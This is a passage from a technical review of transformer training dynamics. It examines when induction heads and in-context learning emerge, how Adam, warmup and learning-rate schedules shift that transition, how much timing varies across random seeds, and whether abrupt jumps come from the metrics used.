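Stars mark the target values. The vectors b and c stand for the shared second layer, a for the first layer used in in-context learning, and d for the first layer used in the hybrid strategy. The last term, with strength r, penalizes keeping both a and d. Singh and colleagues gave d 160 components and a only 20, so d takes longer to learn. If μ is above zero, in-context learning can never bring the loss to its minimum, so a grows first and then returns to zero as d takes over. If μ is zero, the faster strategy stays.

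Most solvable models are trained on tasks that only in-context learning can solve. They may therefore overestimate how long in-context learning takes to emerge in models trained on text, where fixed associations could help to build copying heads that induction then uses. The result of Edelman and colleagues suggests that learning a simpler solution first can instead delay induction. The difference probably depends on what the earlier and later solutions share. Counting single tokens biases the first layer towards attending to the wrong position, whereas the hybrid strategy trains a second layer that in-context learning can use. Nobody has established which effect is larger for the word frequencies and common pairs that language models learn first.

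The mathematical model also suggested a way to stop in-context learning from fading. When the matching image in the context was identical to the third image, rather than another example of its class, in-context learning lasted to the end of training. The same change made it last in 12-layer transformers with MLPs, where it fades much more slowly anyway. Simple copying is less likely to fade in text because repeated tokens are identical, although the heads that perform it can change.

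### Abilities that copying does not cover

An induction head can only supply an answer that already appears in the prompt. In *Beyond Induction Heads*, Minegishi, Furuta and colleagues (2025) trained two-layer attention models, followed by an MLP classifier, on a problem where this is not enough. The data contain three tasks, each assigning its own labels to 64 classes of items. A prompt shows four labelled items from one task and then a new item, so the model has to work out which task applies and recall the label that task gives the new item.

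Accuracy rose in three jumps. It first levelled off at 30–40%, because the model used only the new item and chose among its three possible labels. It then reached about 75%, when the model also attended to the labels in the prompt but did not match them to their items. It reached 100% after the first layer learned to combine each item with its label, as a previous-token head does.

A simpler version with two tasks shows why labels alone help. Suppose an item's label is a in one task and b in the other. If b appears in the prompt next to a different item, and no two items in a task share a label, the answer must be a. With four examples and K classes, this gives an accuracy of

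½ · (1 + 4/(K − 1))

or 79% for K = 8 and 56% for K = 32. Models that Minegishi and colleagues restricted to this strategy matched the formula closely. As K grows, the second level approaches the first, and in the main experiment the middle stage disappeared when there were many classes. When the data contained only one task, accuracy rose in a single jump. The number of transitions can therefore depend on the task and not just on the architecture.

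With two heads per layer, accuracy rose smoothly, but attention patterns within one head still changed abruptly. Minegishi and colleagues also found related attention patterns in GPT2-XL, a 48-layer language model. They could examine only the finished model, so this finding does not show that its few-shot ability developed in the same stages.

For language models, the best evidence on timing comes from Yin and Steinhardt, who followed seven Pythia models through eight checkpoints. They tracked both induction heads and function vector heads. In larger models, few-shot accuracy depends mainly on function vector heads, whose outputs contain a compact representation of the task that a prompt demonstrates. To identify these heads, they shuffled the labels in a prompt, replaced one head's output with its average over correctly labelled prompts, and measured how much the probability of the right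 answer recovered.

Induction heads appeared around step 1,000 (about 2 billion tokens) and function vector heads around step 16,000 (about 34 billion tokens). Induction scores rose sharply and then levelled off, while function vector scores increased gradually until the end of training. Few-shot accuracy began to rise around when induction heads formed and kept improving long afterwards. A theory of induction heads might therefore predict when few-shot accuracy starts to improve, but not how it develops over the rest of training.

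Yin and Steinhardt found that many function vector heads started out with high induction scores, which fell as their function vector scores rose, and they never saw the reverse. They suggest that induction is a stepping stone to the more complex function vector mechanism, though some function vector heads never had high induction scores. Removing function vector heads with low induction scores substantially reduces few-shot accuracy, which should not happen if these heads work by combining induction with something else. Yin and Steinhardt propose removing induction heads during training to see whether function vector heads still develop. If function vector heads then came later or not at all, the timing of the induction transition would be informative about few-shot learning as well as copying.

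## How do Adam, warmup and learning-rate schedules shift the transition?

Solvable models predict when a transition happens in gradient-flow time, whereas real training is measured in steps. Converting steps to gradient-flow time is easy for plain gradient descent with a small, constant learning rate. But most language models are trained with Adam, which rescales the update to every weight, and with a learning rate that rises and then falls. Adam matters most because it can remove the dependence on starting weights that distinguishes the theories from one another.

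### Counting time by the summed learning rate

In gradient descent, step k moves the weights by the learning rate η_k times the gradient. Gradient flow travels about the same distance in η_k units of time, so after n steps the elapsed time is

t = η_1 + η_2 + ... + η_n

At a constant learning rate η, a transition at time T comes after T/η steps, so halving the rate doubles the number of steps. *What Happens During the Loss Plateau?* (2025) describes small transformers trained with stochastic gradient descent (SGD), plain gradient descent on random batches. At a rate of 0.1, their loss plateaued and then dropped suddenly, and smaller rates typically gave much longer plateaus. This agrees with the predicted direction but doesn't test whether halving the rate doubles the number of steps.

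A formula's time can't be used directly to forecast step counts in a real run. Muşat and colleagues use a learning rate of one, so time in their equations is the summed learning rate, and with 100 item-label pairs the loss drops at about 25,000. For the smallest Pythia model, *Pythia* (Biderman, Schoelkopf and colleagues, 2023) reports 143,000 steps and a peak rate of 0.001, which decays to a tenth of that value. Those rates add up to about 79, far short of 25,000, although the two scales aren't really comparable because a language model has far more weights and a different loss.

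### How Adam treats small gradients

For each weight w, Adam keeps a running average m of the gradient g and a running average v of its square:

m ← β₁m + (1 − β₁)g

v ← β₂v + (1 − β₂)g²

w ← w − η · m/(√v + ε)

Adam keeps running averages of the gradient g and its square, called m and v, and corrects both for starting at zero. Pythia used β₁ = 0.9, β₂ = 0.95 and ε = 10⁻⁸, so the averages cover roughly the last 10 and 20 steps. If the gradient is steady over those steps, m is close to g and √v is close to |g|. The weight then moves by about the learning rate η, whether the gradient is large or a thousand times smaller. In the limiting case, sign descent, every weight moves by a fixed amount h at each step, and the sign of its gradient determines only the direction.

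Sign descent changes the three-factor model completely. Three equal weights a have to bring their product a³ to a target of 1, and the product reaches half of it when a = 0.794. Each step adds h, so this takes

(0.794 − a0)/h steps

which is 0.78/h from a start of 0.01 and 0.79/h from 0.0001. Under gradient flow, the same two starts give waits that differ by a factor of a hundred. With two factors the number of steps is 0.70/h or 0.71/h, so the difference between two and three factors nearly disappears as well.

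The rise also becomes far less abrupt. With three factors, the climb from 10% to 90% of the target takes 0.50/h steps, about 0.64 times as long as the wait before it. Under gradient flow, that ratio is at most 0.02. Including ε adds only about ε/(a0·h) steps, so the 1/a0 dependence returns only when the starting weights are nearly as small as 10⁻⁸.

An experiment that varies the starting weights to tell these theories apart therefore needs plain gradient descent. With Adam, if changing the starting weights made no difference, either the two-factor theory could be right or the optimiser could have hidden the effect. Ahn, Yun and colleagues (2023), in *Linear attention is (maybe) all you need (to understand transformer optimization)*, merged the key and query matrices and found loss curves largely similar to those with separate matrices. Adam may be one reason, though their starting weights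 may also have been too large for a difference to appear.

In the induction-head model of Muşat and colleagues, exact sign descent would remove the N² law, because its step size does not depend on the size of the gradients, which become small when N is large. All three weights would reach ½ after about 0.5/h steps. They would still emerge in the proven order, but with a lag of only a step or two.

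In real transformers, the softmax can shrink the gradients of the query and key weights. When a position has a share s of the attention, its share rises with its score at a rate of s(1 − s), which is about 0.001 for uniform attention over 1,000 positions. *Eureka-Moments in Transformers* (2023) traces vanishing query and key gradients to this derivative. *Understanding the Difficulty of Training Transformers* (2020) reports that weights inside the softmax have smaller gradients than other weights, but that adaptive optimisers such as Adam still give them updates of similar size. Adam should therefore speed up the formation of attention patterns in particular.

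### Why plateaus persist with Adam

Models trained with Adam can still have long plateaus. Gopalani, Lubana and Hu (2024), in *Abrupt Learning in Transformers*, trained BERT, a transformer that reads tokens on both sides of a gap, to fill in missing entries of 7 × 7 matrices. They used Adam with a constant learning rate of 0.0001 and no warmup. The loss plateaued until about step 15,000 and then dropped sharply, so a sudden transition doesn't require a changing learning rate.

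On the plateau, the model copied the visible entries and output zero for the missing ones. Gopalani and colleagues took the model at step 4,000 and replaced its attention weights with those from the end of training. Its error on missing entries barely changed, staying at about 0.22, so the trained attention weights didn't help until other parts of the network had changed too. In the three-factor model, every weight's gradient points in the right direction from the start, even when it is small. In a network, the gradient on one part may not point in a useful direction until another part has changed, and Adam rescales gradients without correcting their direction.

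The other main reason is probably noise, because each batch gives only a sample of the gradient. If the sampling noise has a standard deviation σ much larger than the average gradient, √v is close to σ. The average step is then about η/σ times the average gradient, so movement is proportional to the gradient again, as in gradient flow. With σ fixed at 0.1, the three-factor model takes about 10/η steps from a start of 0.01 and 1,000/η from 0.0001, which restores the hundredfold difference.

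This example overstates the effect of starting weights. Some of the noise reaches a weight through the same small factors as the signal, and Adam cancels the factors they share. At a learning rate of 0.001, a single step can also move a weight by ten times a starting value of 0.0001, and 100 steps in random directions typically move it by about 0.01. Very small weights therefore don't stay small for long, so the starting scale probably matters less under Adam than in the theory, but still matters.

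Noise could also explain why batch size affects timing, which gradient flow cannot. Averaging over twice as many independent samples divides σ by √2, so when noise dominates, Adam should need 29% fewer steps. In the repeated runs of Aoyama and colleagues, each doubling of batch size or context length cut the number of updates by just over 30% at moderate sizes. The agreement is close for a rough argument that assumes an optimiser like Adam and treats the tokens in a window as independent. Under SGD, noise does not change the mean step, so if this explanation is right, most of the batch-size effect should disappear when the runs are repeated with SGD.

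*Beyond a Single Explanation of the Adam-SGD Gap* (Zhang, Islamov and colleagues, 2026) reports similar results from a broader comparison, with learning rate and momentum tuned for both optimisers on text, images, genomes and graphs. When the number of training samples was held constant, larger batches shifted the advantage from SGD to Adam, as one would expect if Adam's steps follow the signal only when batches are large enough to reveal it. On text, with batches of 1,024 sequences, SGD's final loss was about 8% higher than Adam's in a GPT model and 10% higher in a model with convolutions in place of attention, so Adam's advantage doesn't require softmax attention. However, a lower final loss doesn't imply an earlier transition.

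Ahn and colleagues found that the gap between Adam and SGD appears even in linear attention. Adam clearly outperformed SGD when they trained three-layer models on in-context regression with five-dimensional inputs. They also measured how uneven the loss curvature was along each optimiser's path by dividing the largest curvature by the median. At iteration 750, this ratio was 1.8 to 9.6 times as high for SGD as for Adam, depending on the data. Linear attention is therefore a reasonable model for studying Adam, but its existing timing formulas describe gradient flow.

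Removing the softmax may also change the loss Adam reaches. *Phase Transitions in Attention* (2026) reports that linear-attention models trained with Adam on a copying task split into two groups, one of which got stuck at a higher loss, while every softmax run reached the lowest loss.

Adam can also break the symmetry that makes the induction-head model solvable. In that model, many weights stay at zero because their average gradient is zero, but with finite batches Adam gives them noisy steps as large as any others. Adam also scales each weight's step separately, so its updates depend on the coordinate system, and the rotation argument behind the proof no longer applies.

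Optimisers that act on whole matrices might behave differently again. Muon rescales a matrix update so that all its main directions have about the same size. Under gradient flow, linear attention with separate keys and queries learns low-variance components last, and Muon should make it learn them earlier. *Muon Outperforms Adam in Tail-End Associative Memory Learning* (2025) reports that Muon learns rare associations better than Adam, which fits this expectation but doesn't show when an induction head forms.

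*Training Dynamics of Softmax Self-Attention* designs an update rule that rescales each layer's weights by the covariance of the layer's inputs. This turns the loss for unlimited data into a matrix version of the two-factor problem. For one variant started from small weights, the paper proves that the excess error shrinks exponentially with the number of steps, down to a floor set by the amount of data. On a small forecasting task, the main method had 98.1% lower test error than AdamW, a common version of Adam, after the same number of steps. The task was not in-context learning, and the proof requires a restricted kind of target. Still, the result suggests that slow attention training depends partly on the optimiser, as well as on the architecture and data.

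None of these experiments changes only the optimiser and then dates induction heads in a model trained on text.

### Warmup compresses the early steps

Most training runs begin with warmup, in which the learning rate rises from near zero to its peak. If it rises in a straight line over W steps, the summed rate after n of those steps is

η_peak · n²/(2W)

*Measuring Structured Predictability in Neural Training Dynamics* (Wang, Tang and Qi, 2026) gives Pythia's warmup as 1% of training, or 1,430 steps. The fitted law of Aoyama and colleagues puts Pythia's emergence point near step 400, well within warmup. At that step the learning rate is 28% of its peak, and the sum of the learning rates over the first 400 steps equals 56 steps at the peak rate.

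Warmup also makes a transition look more abrupt when plotted against steps, because later steps cover more gradient-flow time. At a constant learning rate, the rise in the two-factor model with starting weights of 0.01 lasts 0.48 times as long as the wait before it. The ratio drops to 0.24 if both fall inside warmup, even though the model and data are the same. Comparisons of abruptness between training runs should therefore use the learning rate summed over steps.

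Adjusting for warmup improves the fitted law's match to Anthropic's small models but worsens its match to Pythia. The transition in Anthropic's models began after about 950 updates, also during warmup. If the learning rate rose linearly, those updates are equivalent to about 320 at the full rate, close to the 360 to 380 that the law predicts. The same adjustment reduces Pythia's count from 400 updates to 56. The law was fitted to raw update counts, and refitting it to adjusted counts would give steeper exponents because Pythia has the largest batches in the fit.

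The later decay of the learning rate hardly affects Pythia's transition. Pythia's learning rate follows a cosine curve down to 10% of its peak, and at step 16,000 it is within about 3% of the peak. Decay matters much more in short runs. The runs of Aoyama and colleagues, with batches of 512 sequences of 1,024 tokens, lasted only about 1,900 updates, and induction heads emerged more than 40% of the way through. By then, the learning rate had fallen to about 62% of its peak if the cosine curve ends at zero.

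This explains part of the levelling-off at large batches. Going from 128 to 512 sequences cut the raw number of updates by 17%, but measured in steps at the full learning rate, the reduction was 25%, from about 920 to 690. The benefit of larger batches still weakens, but less than it does in the raw counts.

### Does a lower learning rate delay larger models?

Pythia's peak learning rate falls from 0.001 in the 70-million-parameter model to 0.00012 in the 6.9-billion-parameter model. Wang and colleagues describe the peak rate as the only part of the training recipe that varies with size. If the transition comes when the learning rates summed over all steps reach a fixed total, it would come 8.3 times as late in the larger model with each model's rate held constant at its peak. If both models reach that total during warmup, the factor is only 2.9, because the sum then grows with the square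 of the step number.

Even a factor of 2.9 corresponds to an exponent of 0.23 on the number of parameters. In the fitted law, that exponent is near zero, and the upper limit of its 95% confidence interval is 0.125. But the regression pools Pythia with GPT-2 style models that all used the same peak learning rate. Judging by the spread of sizes, each family supplies roughly half of the information about the effect of size. An exponent of 0.23 in Pythia and zero in the others could then average to about 0.1, so the pooled result doesn't rule out a delay in Pythia.

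The larger model's greater width is a reason to expect its lower learning rate to cause little or no delay. Adam moves a weight by at most about the learning rate per step. By step 400, a weight in the 70-million-parameter model has moved by no more than about 0.06, and one in the 6.9-billion-parameter model by about 0.007. An induction head must therefore form from the sum of many small changes. Each output of a weight matrix is a sum whose number of terms equals the model's width, so if the changes reinforce each other, their combined effect per step grows with the learning rate multiplied by the width.

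With the settings reported by Biderman and colleagues, this product varies only by a factor of two and has no clear trend with model size. The other transition steps in the table are calculated from an assumed transition at step 400 in the 1-billion-parameter model.

| Pythia model | Width | Peak rate | Rate × width | Predicted step, from rate alone | Predicted step, from rate × width |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
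| 70M | 512 | 0.001 | 0.51 | 220 | 440 |
| 160M | 768 | 0.0006 | 0.46 | 280 | 460 |
| 410M | 1,024 | 0.0003 | 0.31 | 400 | 570 |
| 1B | 2,048 | 0.0003 | 0.61 | 400 | 400 |
| 2.8B | 2,560 | 0.00016 | 0.41 | 550 | 490 |
| 6.9B | 4,096 | 0.00012 | 0.49 | 630 | 450 |

The width correction is rough because an attention score depends on both a query matrix and a key matrix, and Pythia's models also differ in depth and head size. The correction also assumes that weights keep moving in a consistent direction. Wang and colleagues measured something close to this in Pythia by counting how often consecutive changes to a weight have the same sign. In the 70-million-parameter model, agreement among the large weight matrices at some point fell below the level expected by chance. But their measurements begin at step 7,000, long after induction heads form.

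Existing Pythia checkpoints could test the two predictions. If the learning rate alone sets the timing, an induction head should start to form 2.9 times later in the largest model in the table (6.9 billion parameters) than in the smallest (70 million). Early checkpoints are about a factor of two apart in training steps, so at least one should show the head forming in the smaller model but not yet in the larger one. If width compensates for the larger model's lower learning rate, the head should start to form at nearly the same step in both.

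## How much does the timing vary between random seeds?

Two training runs with the same model, data, optimiser and learning rate can still differ, because a random number generator sets the starting weights and shuffles the data. Changing the seed, the number that starts this generator, can affect when induction heads form, which heads become induction heads, and perhaps whether any form at all. Most published formation times for models trained on text come from a single run per setting, so their usefulness depends on how much the timing varies between seeds.

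### How much spread the theories allow

In the solvable induction-head model, every run starts with zero weights and follows the exact average gradient, so the timing doesn't vary between seeds. Any variation in real training must come from random starting weights and random batches, which the model leaves out.

Theories that start from small random weights allow some spread in timing, and its size depends on the number of factors. Suppose a head's effective starting size a0 is the absolute value of a number drawn from a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 0.01. A quarter of seeds then start above 0.0115 and a quarter below 0.0032. Starting at 0.0032 instead of 0.0115 makes the wait 29% longer in the two-factor model and 3.6 times as long in the three-factor model.

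Timing varies less when a model has several heads. If eight heads start independently and the one with the largest starting weights determines the timing, the same comparison gives 10% with two factors and 50% with three. With 100 heads, the three-factor figure falls to about 21%. The theory therefore gives a reason to expect less spread in larger models. But these figures assume gradient flow, and Adam can make the wait nearly independent of the starting weights, so a small spread across runs with Adam wouldn't favour either model.

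### Three seeds per setting

Aoyama and colleagues repeated six of their settings with two additional seeds each. The table converts their results to updates and tokens.

| Batch size | Context | Average emergence point (updates) | Standard deviation | Standard deviation (million tokens) | Gap between checkpoints (million tokens) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 64 | 20,300 | 15% | 3 | 10 |
| 16 | 256 | 6,700 | 16% | 4 | 10 |
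| 16 | 1,024 | 3,200 | 7% | 4 | 10 |
| 16 | 2,048 | 2,900 | 2% | 2 | 10 |
| 128 | 1,024 | 970 | 5% | 7 | 100 |
| 512 | 1,024 | 810 | 8% | 35 | 100 |

The percentages assume that the values in the original table are base-10 logarithms of update counts. The table describes them as numbers of updates, but they range only from 2.910 to 4.308, with standard deviations of 0.008 to 0.064. On the base-10 assumption, the lowest value represents 813 updates, close to the 809 that the fitted law gives for that setting. If the values were natural logarithms, the highest would represent 74 updates, or about 76,000 tokens, which is before the first checkpoint.

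If all six settings have the same underlying spread, pooling them gives a standard deviation of about 10%, with a 95% interval of roughly 7% to 17%. This is small next to the 25-fold difference between settings, so one run per setting is enough to show the large effects of batch size and context length, but not to establish a difference of 10% or 20%.

Every standard deviation is smaller than the gap between checkpoints. The fitted line segments can still separate the runs, but some of the spread may be error in the fit. At a batch size of 16, the spread seems to shrink as the context grows, perhaps because more tokens per update reduce the noise. But it doesn't shrink consistently as the batch grows, and a standard deviation estimated from three runs can easily be wrong by a factor of two.

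### What the refitted law does to a forecast

Aoyama and colleagues also refitted their law to the six settings, once for each seed. The average exponent for batch size was −0.47, compared with −0.37 in the main fit, so doubling the batch size would cut the number of updates by 28% instead of 23%. The exponent for context length barely changed, from −0.62 to −0.59.

Variation between seeds probably did not cause this change. The batch exponent had a standard deviation of 0.026 across seeds, about a quarter of the change. The choice of settings is a more likely cause, since the refit uses only three batch sizes and leaves out the Pythia models.

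The change matters more the further the law is extrapolated. At Pythia's settings, the refitted law predicts about 330 updates and the main fit about 410. If each update contains 2,048 sequences of 8,192 tokens, they predict about 104 and 135 updates, or 1.7 and 2.3 billion tokens. Both forecasts assume that larger updates keep reducing the number of updates needed. If that number instead levels off near 800, as the largest batches in the experiment suggest, induction heads would form at about 13 billion tokens. Uncertainty about the form of the law is therefore far larger than the spread between seeds.

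### Ten seeds at Pythia's settings

To study how stable training is, *PolyPythias* (van der Wal, Lesci and colleagues, 2025) trained nine new versions of each of five Pythia models, with 14, 31, 70, 160 and 410 million parameters. With the originals, there are ten seeds per size. Each seed changes both the starting weights and the contents of the batches, so these runs can't separate the effect of the starting weights from that of the data. Even the sequences differ between seeds, because the training program shuffles documents before packing them into sequences.

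Across sizes and seeds, accuracy on standard benchmarks began to improve around step 1,000. Van der Wal and colleagues connect this with earlier findings on when induction heads form, but they did not score induction heads in each run. The benchmark results are evidence against very long delays in some seeds, but they can't measure a spread of 10% around the law's estimate. That spread would be about 40 steps, far less than the gaps between checkpoints at that stage.

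The released checkpoints could still give an estimate. If induction heads are partway through forming at step 512, runs that are further ahead should have higher prefix-matching scores at that step. Dividing the differences in score by the slope of the score curve would give rough differences in time.

Van der Wal and colleagues did measure the timing of other changes. For each model size, they fitted a statistical model with five hidden states to statistics of the weights, such as their overall magnitude, and recorded when each run changed state. In the three smallest models, the first change came at step 5,000 to 7,000 on average, with a standard deviation of 10–14% of the average. In the 160-million-parameter model, it came at step 2,000 for every seed. In the 410-million-parameter model, it came at step 18,000 on average, with a standard deviation of 22,600 steps, even without the two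 outlier runs described below. A standard deviation larger than the average suggests that a few runs changed state much later than the rest.

These results don't show the spread shrinking with model size. They are also weak evidence about induction heads, because the changes happen well after the expected transition and a state fitted to one model size may not mean the same thing at another.

Only two of the 50 runs, seeds 3 and 4 of the 410-million-parameter model, were outliers in final accuracy. Both had sudden spikes in training loss. *Establishing a Scale for Kullback-Leibler Divergence in Language Models Across Various Settings* (2025) identifies the same two runs by comparing the final models' predictions. Such failures affect a model's final quality but are not evidence that its induction heads formed late.

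### Waiting times in small tasks

The spread can be larger in small experiments. *Marginals Before Conditionals* (2026), which studies training that has to escape from a saddle point, reports a waiting time of 10,867 steps with a standard deviation of 3,349, or 31%, over three seeds. It attributes this spread to chance in how quickly training lines up with a shallow escape direction. The seed comparison includes only conditions in which all three runs finished within 50,000 steps, which could hide the longest waits. The result shows how much a saddle can amplify small differences between runs, though it is not a measurement of induction heads.

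*What needs to go right for an induction head?* gives more direct evidence that seeds matter for in-context learning. Extra labels usually delay learning, but with some seeds a network learned 15 labels as quickly as 10. Comparing a single run at each label count could therefore have missed the delay.

The order of events during training varies less between seeds than their timing. In *The Mechanistic Basis of Data Dependence and Abrupt Learning*, Reddy (2024) trained two-layer attention networks with six seeds on a task with eight labelled items in the context. The learning curves nearly coincided after he shifted them so that in-context accuracy crossed 50% at the same point in every run. In each run, the network first learned to choose among the labels in the context, and then attention to the previous token and to the correct label appeared together at the transition. Because shifting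 the curves removes any difference in when the transition happened, the result supports theories about the order and shape of learning but doesn't show that the timing is predictable.

### Which heads form

Heads within a layer are numbered arbitrarily, since swapping two heads along with their weights doesn't change the model's output. A useful way to compare seeds is therefore to look for a head's counterpart anywhere in the same layer of the other model.

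Bali, Stanley and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying LLM Attention-Head Stability*, made this comparison for 26 model designs. They trained each two-, four- and eight-layer design 50 times and each 12-layer design five times. For each head, they found the most similar attention pattern in the same layer of another run, then averaged the similarity scores over runs, with 1 meaning identical patterns. In one eight-layer model, the average score fell from about 1.0 in the first layer to 0.70 in the fifth.

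Heads in the middle layers matched worst across seeds, and the gap between the most and least stable layers was wider in deeper models. Larger models therefore don't seem to have a more predictable set of heads. Bali and colleagues found that AdamW narrowed the gap with almost no change in the loss, so part of the variation depends on the optimiser. Their scores cover all attention heads, and the results could differ for induction heads alone.

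Starting weights may affect which head becomes an induction head. In *What needs to go right for an induction head?*, heads that learned faster tended to become the strongest, but the relationship was loose across 40 heads from five seeds. Predicting which head will become an induction head is probably harder than predicting when one will, because any head that forms early enough determines the timing.

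Models can also make similar predictions with different attention heads. *Convergence and Divergence of Language Models under Different Random Seeds* (Fehlauer, Mahowald and Pimentel, 2025) compared the output probabilities of five PolyPythias seeds at each model size. The runs' predictions became more alike until about step 256, while the models learned how common each token is. They then diverged sharply until about step 2,000, and slowly became more alike again from around the time in-context learning scores rose.

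Differences in timing could explain part of the divergence, since runs that go through the same change at different times will disagree for a while. They can't easily explain all of it, because agreement recovered slowly, and never really did in the smallest models. Larger models recovered faster, even though the 410-million-parameter set included one of the outlier runs. Greater size therefore seems to make the outputs of different runs more alike, although some of their attention heads differ more as depth increases.

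### Whether the ability forms at all

For some abilities, the random seed can determine whether a model succeeds or fails. In *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2025) trained small transformers to add numbers of up to 35 digits and tested them on 40-digit numbers, with 200 seeds at each model size. At many sizes, the scores fell into two clusters, one of failed runs and one of successful runs.

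When scores from different seeds fall into two clusters, gradual improvement with scale can look like a jump. Suppose a successful run scores 90% and a failed one 5%, and a larger model raises the chance of success from 30% to 70%. The average over many seeds rises from about 31% to 65%, but the most common score jumps from 5% to 90%. Someone who trains one model of each size has a 49% chance of seeing that jump. In the addition task, Zhao and colleagues found such a jump in the most common score, while the average rose more smoothly.

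An average over many seeds can also jump if the chance of success changes quickly. In a grammar task, average accuracy rose from near zero to about 80% when sentences supporting the correct rule reached 10% of the training data. Even then, some seeds stayed at 0% while others scored 80–100%. These clusters of seeds remained when Zhao and colleagues measured the loss, so they were not just a product of scoring answers as right or wrong.

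Increasing a model's size can remove these clusters or create them. Zhao and colleagues replaced the last attention layer and output layer of two Qwen2.5 language models with random weights, then trained each on a mixture of news and exam questions with 80 seeds. The model with 0.5 billion parameters learned the multiple-choice format in some runs but not others, while the model with 1.5 billion learned it in every run. In the grammar task, three-layer models clustered around 70%, whereas six-layer models split between 100% and 0%.

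These experiments vary model size or training data, so they don't show how training time affects the chance of success. But averaging over seeds can similarly make sudden jumps look gradual on curves plotted against time. If every run jumps instantly and the jump times have a standard deviation of 10% of the typical wait, the average takes about 26% of that wait to rise from 10% to 90% of its final value. Researchers should therefore measure abruptness in each run before averaging.

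Induction heads seem to form reliably at ordinary settings. They formed in all 18 runs of the replication by Aoyama and colleagues, but with so few runs the true failure rate could be as high as 15%. Seeds may matter more when the data has barely enough repetition for the heads to form. Aoyama and colleagues mapped that boundary with only one model for each combination of frequency and reliability, so a model that formed no induction heads there may just have had an unlucky seed. Repeating the settings near the boundary with dozens of seeds would show whether the scores split into two clusters or weaken gradually in every run.

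## Is the transition abrupt, or does the metric make it look so?

Averaging over seeds can smooth out sudden changes, but a scoring rule can make gradual improvement look sudden. Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo (2023), in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?*, offered the scoring rule as an explanation for apparent jumps in what language models can do. Wei, Tay and colleagues (2022), in *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models*, had called an ability emergent if larger models have it and smaller ones do not, so that nobody could predict it by extrapolating from the smaller models.

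### How a harsh metric creates a jump

Suppose an answer is ten tokens long and is scored by exact match, which gives credit only if all ten are right. A model that gets each token right with probability p, independently of the others, gets the whole answer right with probability p^10. For p = 0.5, 0.7 and 0.9, that is about 0.001, 0.03 and 0.35. Both steps raise p by 0.2, but the second raises the score about twelve times as much as the first. On a test of 200 questions, a model with p = 0.5 would probably get none right and seem to lack the ability.

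This jump disappears when the score gives partial credit. Quanta Magazine reports that when Schaeffer and colleagues rescored addition problems this way, the number of correct digits rose gradually and predictably with model size.

The magazine also reports that other scientists don't think this fully dispels the notion of emergence. One reason for doubt is that a sum with one wrong digit is still wrong, so partial credit can be irrelevant. Also, according to the survey *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (2025), continuous metrics smooth out some jumps but not others, including reorganisations inside models and clusters of failed and successful seeds. The clusters that Zhao and colleagues found in the loss are an example.

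Schaeffer and colleagues' argument is still useful for forecasting. Someone who saw per-token accuracy rise from 0.5 to 0.7, and expected another equal step to 0.9, could have predicted the exact-match score of 0.35. But this works only if per-token accuracy improves steadily.

### From model size to training time

Schaeffer and colleagues made their argument about model size, but the arithmetic of exact match also applies over training time. A jump in few-shot accuracy during training could therefore also come from the metric.

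Models of different sizes, however, come from separate training runs, so seeing what happens between two sizes requires training another model. Within one run, researchers can save more checkpoints and follow individual heads through the change. Solvable models also predict a plateau and a drop in the loss, which is already a continuous measure. For induction heads, the question is therefore whether continuous measures change sharply too.

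The transition also appears in continuous metrics. The in-context learning score and the prefix-matching score of Olsson and colleagues both rise during it. The training loss curve has a bump, which is the only place where they found the loss improving at an increasing rate.

Aoyama and colleagues compared four measures in a 125-million-parameter model: the prefix-matching score, the best head's contribution to the correct token's logit, accuracy on repeated tokens, and the mean rank of the correct token among all 50,257 tokens in the vocabulary. All four changed abruptly at about the same time, though accuracy changed slightly later than the others.

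With batches of 512 sequences, the mean rank improved abruptly, but accuracy, a harsh metric, hid this transition and wrongly suggested that the model had failed to learn the task.

Accuracy can rise abruptly even when the correct token's logit rises steadily. Suppose the logits of all the tokens are normally distributed and the correct token's logit starts at the average. As it rises, its rank falls from about 25,000 to 8,000 after one standard deviation, 1,100 after two and 70 after three. Accuracy stays below 10% until the logit is 3.9 standard deviations above the average, then reaches 90% at 4.6. If training ends at three standard deviations, accuracy is still near zero even though the model has learned a great deal.

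The same calculation shows why the mean rank is good evidence. If the logit rose steadily, the rank would fall fastest at the start, so an abrupt drop after a delay points to a real acceleration inside the model. Mean rank also has a clear baseline, because any ranking that ignores the context puts random tokens at about 25,000 on average.

### How plotting and averaging change the picture

On a linear axis, a rise in score between 1 and 3 billion tokens takes up less than 1% of a run of 300 billion tokens and looks like a vertical line. On a logarithmic axis that starts at 1 million tokens, it takes up about 9%. But a logarithmic axis can also mislead. A score that rises at a constant rate per token from the first step makes 90% of its gain in the last tenfold increase in tokens, so it looks flat for most of the plot and then shoots up.

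Plotting a curve against tokens instead of steps changes its shape only if the number of tokens per step changes during the run. Olsson and colleagues increased the tokens per step in their two largest models after about 2.15 billion tokens, just before the reported transition window, so the transition in those models looks faster when plotted against steps.

Checkpoint spacing limits how sharp a change anyone can detect. In Anthropic's full-scale models, checkpoints are a factor of two apart. If a score is low at one checkpoint and high at the next, the rise took no longer than all the training before the first of the two, but it could have been much faster.

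How abrupt the transition looks also depends on whether one reports the best head or the average over heads. Aoyama and colleagues report the best head at each checkpoint. If one of 16 heads scores 0.9 while the others stay at 0.01, the average is only 0.07. Averaging also obscures when each head forms if several form at different times. But the best score can be high by chance when the context is short. In a simulation of random attention, Aoyama and colleagues found that a score had to reach 0.72 at a context of 4 tokens, and 0.16 at 16 tokens, to count as better than chance.

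The in-context learning score depends on which two token positions it compares. Olsson and colleagues chose the 50th and 500th somewhat arbitrarily, so they also looked at how the loss changes along the whole context. Before the transition, the loss largely stopped improving around token 50, and afterwards it kept improving beyond that point, so the sudden change is in the use of longer contexts. A score that compared the 5th and 50th tokens would probably show substantial in-context learning even before the transition.

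### Smooth parts and smooth totals

Even a continuous measure such as attention can turn a steady change into an S-shaped curve. Suppose a head attends over 75 positions, about the average in the usual prefix-matching test, and its attention score for the correct position starts equal to the others and rises steadily. The softmax gives that position 1.3% of the attention at first, 10% when its score is 2.1 above the others, half when it is 4.3 above and 90% when it is 6.5 above. Some of the sharpness in a prefix-matching curve therefore comes from the softmax and can appear without a plateau in the weights.

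The reverse also happens, when many sudden changes add up to a smooth total. Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Smooth Scaling Laws Hide Stepwise Token Learning*, followed the loss on individual tokens in their contexts while a 1.5-billion-parameter model trained on 300 billion tokens. They described each token's loss at step a by

ℓ(a) ≈ ℓ_post + Δ · [1 − σ(λ(a − τ))]

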